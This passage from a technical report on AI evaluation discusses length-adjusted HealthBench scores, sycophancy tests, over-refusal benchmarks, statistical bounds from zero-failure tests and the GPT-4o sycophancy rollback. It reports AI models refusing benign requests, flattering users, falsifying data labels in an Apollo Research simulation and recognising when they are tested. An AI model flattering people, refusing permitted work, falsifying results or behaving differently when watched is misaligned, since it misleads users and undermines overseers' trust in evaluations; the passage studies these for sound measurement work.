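Some evaluations have their own length coefficient. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, gives points for meeting criteria, so long answers have more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI estimated this rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The table also includes a newer model's result, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

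| Model | Average characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score to the lowest and GPT-6 Astra from the lowest to the highest. The adjusted score is the fairer comparison of quality at equal length. But patients read answers at their actual length, so a drop in the unadjusted score may mean that the answers have lost useful advice. Developers should report both scores, as OpenAI does.

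A model can pass a sycophancy test by never changing its answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measure how often a model abandons a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a reference note that supports the right one. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, with or without also training it to accept evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

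| Test questions | Resist only: gives in to pressure | Resist only: accepts evidence | Both: gives in to pressure | Both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (maths) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only for resistance made the model give in less often on all four sets of questions, but it also made the model much less willing to accept evidence on fact-checking and maths. A developer who measured only how often the model gives in would miss this second effect. Training the model both to resist and to accept evidence avoided the effect on three of the four sets, but made the model give in more often on maths.

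Newer models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. By this measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it is also much less willing to believe a source described as reliable. Half of the suggested answers were wrong, so Opus 5 sometimes stayed correct by rejecting them. Reporting the rates separately for right and wrong suggestions would show how often.

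The results of sycophancy tests can also depend on the length penalty. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers a model abandons when challenged and the wrong ones it corrects, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much the model may write before answering. When the model has room to reason, even a challenge with no new information can help it find its mistakes. A developer who changes λ_length should therefore retest sycophancy.

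Quiz questions don't measure tone. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test of needless contradiction should therefore include good plans and good writing, to check whether the model still gives praise when it is deserved.

Training on sycophancy might also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In April 2026, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers. The paper measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that could easily be chance (p =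 0.38).

The paper then fitted a correction to each model's confidence, which left an error of 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for a model trained on correct answers. The paper attributes the difference to lasting damage from the sycophancy reward, but the original model's error after correction was 0.060, worse than both. The reward also included a bonus for confident wording, so even a clear effect could have come from that bonus rather than from rewarding sycophancy. Developers have a better reason to monitor confidence when they use a length penalty, since Lamparth and colleagues found that stated confidence rose under one while accuracy fell.

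For the harm penalty, two common tests of over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, covering ten sensitive categories. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal.

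Refusal rates can vary a lot by subject and wording. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on requests about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Across all the requests, benign or not, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate went from 0.6% to 86.7% when the framing changed. An overall refusal rate can't show whether a model refused the right requests. OpenAI's chart for GPT-6 Astra instead plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

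### What zero failures can show

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model fails with probability p on each of 3,000 independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p ≈ 0.1%. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, which could still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million answers. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

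The bound is weaker if the trials aren't independent. If the 3,000 answers consist of ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the answers to any one prompt always succeed or fail together, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound rises to 1%. The benign refusal rates in *RefusalBench* come from 12 prompts asked five times each, so they are less precise than rates from 60 separate prompts would be. Missed failures also weaken the bound, which rises from 0.1% to 0.2% if the judge detects only half of them.

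The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test, and the same is true of the error bound on Chittepu and colleagues' held-out safety test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Testing with only the second prompt would have put the failure rate below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the 0.17% measured with the original prompt.

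### Live traffic and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in most checks before release but failed once people used it. It combined changes meant to better use user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, including the click-based reward that it later blamed in part for weakening the main reward signal.

Changes that are harmless individually can add up to sycophancy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and that one change narrows this gap by 0.4 and another by 0.3. The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, which testing the changes separately can't reveal.

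OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and launched the update.

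The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, the reward encourages it, and flattery also improves the test results. Running the test on more users would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

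OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

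### Training on a sycophancy score

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. The card doesn't give the signal's coefficient.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score | Change in live prevalence compared with GPT-4o |
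|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 | – |

The live figures come from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests. The main model's offline score fell by 64%, close to the reductions in live traffic, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to the test conversations. The comparison is between two whole models, so other changes in training may have contributed. OpenAI didn't report a rate of needless disagreement alongside these results, so overcorrection can't be ruled out.

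The card doesn't describe how OpenAI identified sycophancy in live traffic. If it used the same grader that supplied the training reward, all the results leave out the sycophancy that grader misses. Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic and the grader catches four-fifths of them, so it flags 8% and misses 2%. After training, it flags 1%, and sycophancy appears to have fallen by 88%. But if the sycophantic answers it misses have grown from 2% to 4% of all answers, the true rate is 5%, and sycophancy has fallen by only half.

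The measure used in training can show whether the policy has learned to satisfy it, and applying it to new conversations can show whether that behaviour carries over. But these results can't show whether the measure correctly identifies the fault it is meant to detect. To check that, developers should use a grader that wasn't used in training, such as people who label a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, just as they already test on prompts held out from training.

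### Current practice

Some of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were made independently of its training. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions.

Many safety tests consist of prompts that earlier models handled badly, so they are sensitive to improvement but unsuitable for estimating how often a fault occurs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update raised the score on new mental-health prompts from 0.273 to 0.926, and on prompts about emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The scores may also exaggerate the improvement, because if developers choose prompts that a model failed on, some of those failures will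 have been due to chance, and the next model will score higher even if it is no better.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI began testing a way to estimate how often a model gives unwanted responses in ordinary use. The method takes real conversations, removes users' identifying details, has the new model rewrite the final response, and labels the result automatically. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of responses might violate its harassment policy. These estimates can be well off. When GPT-5.4 rewrote responses in its own past conversations, the measured rates differed from those in the original traffic. The method also keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed, so it can't show how a more flattering model would change what users write next.

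Developers need to check automatic labels by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Without that check, a developer might have raised λ_harm and taught the model to refuse legitimate translations.

The model should also be tested at the settings people ordinarily use. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for the vast majority of use.

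Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could make their behaviour in tests unrepresentative. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the models may have recognised other tests without saying so. Apollo Research found awareness in 41% to 51% of its own samples and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

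Those tests were designed to detect deception and sabotage, but the same problem could affect sycophancy tests. A quiz question followed by a wrong suggestion looks much more like a test than a user's worried message about a business plan does, so a model that keeps its correct answer to the quiz question may still flatter the user about the plan.
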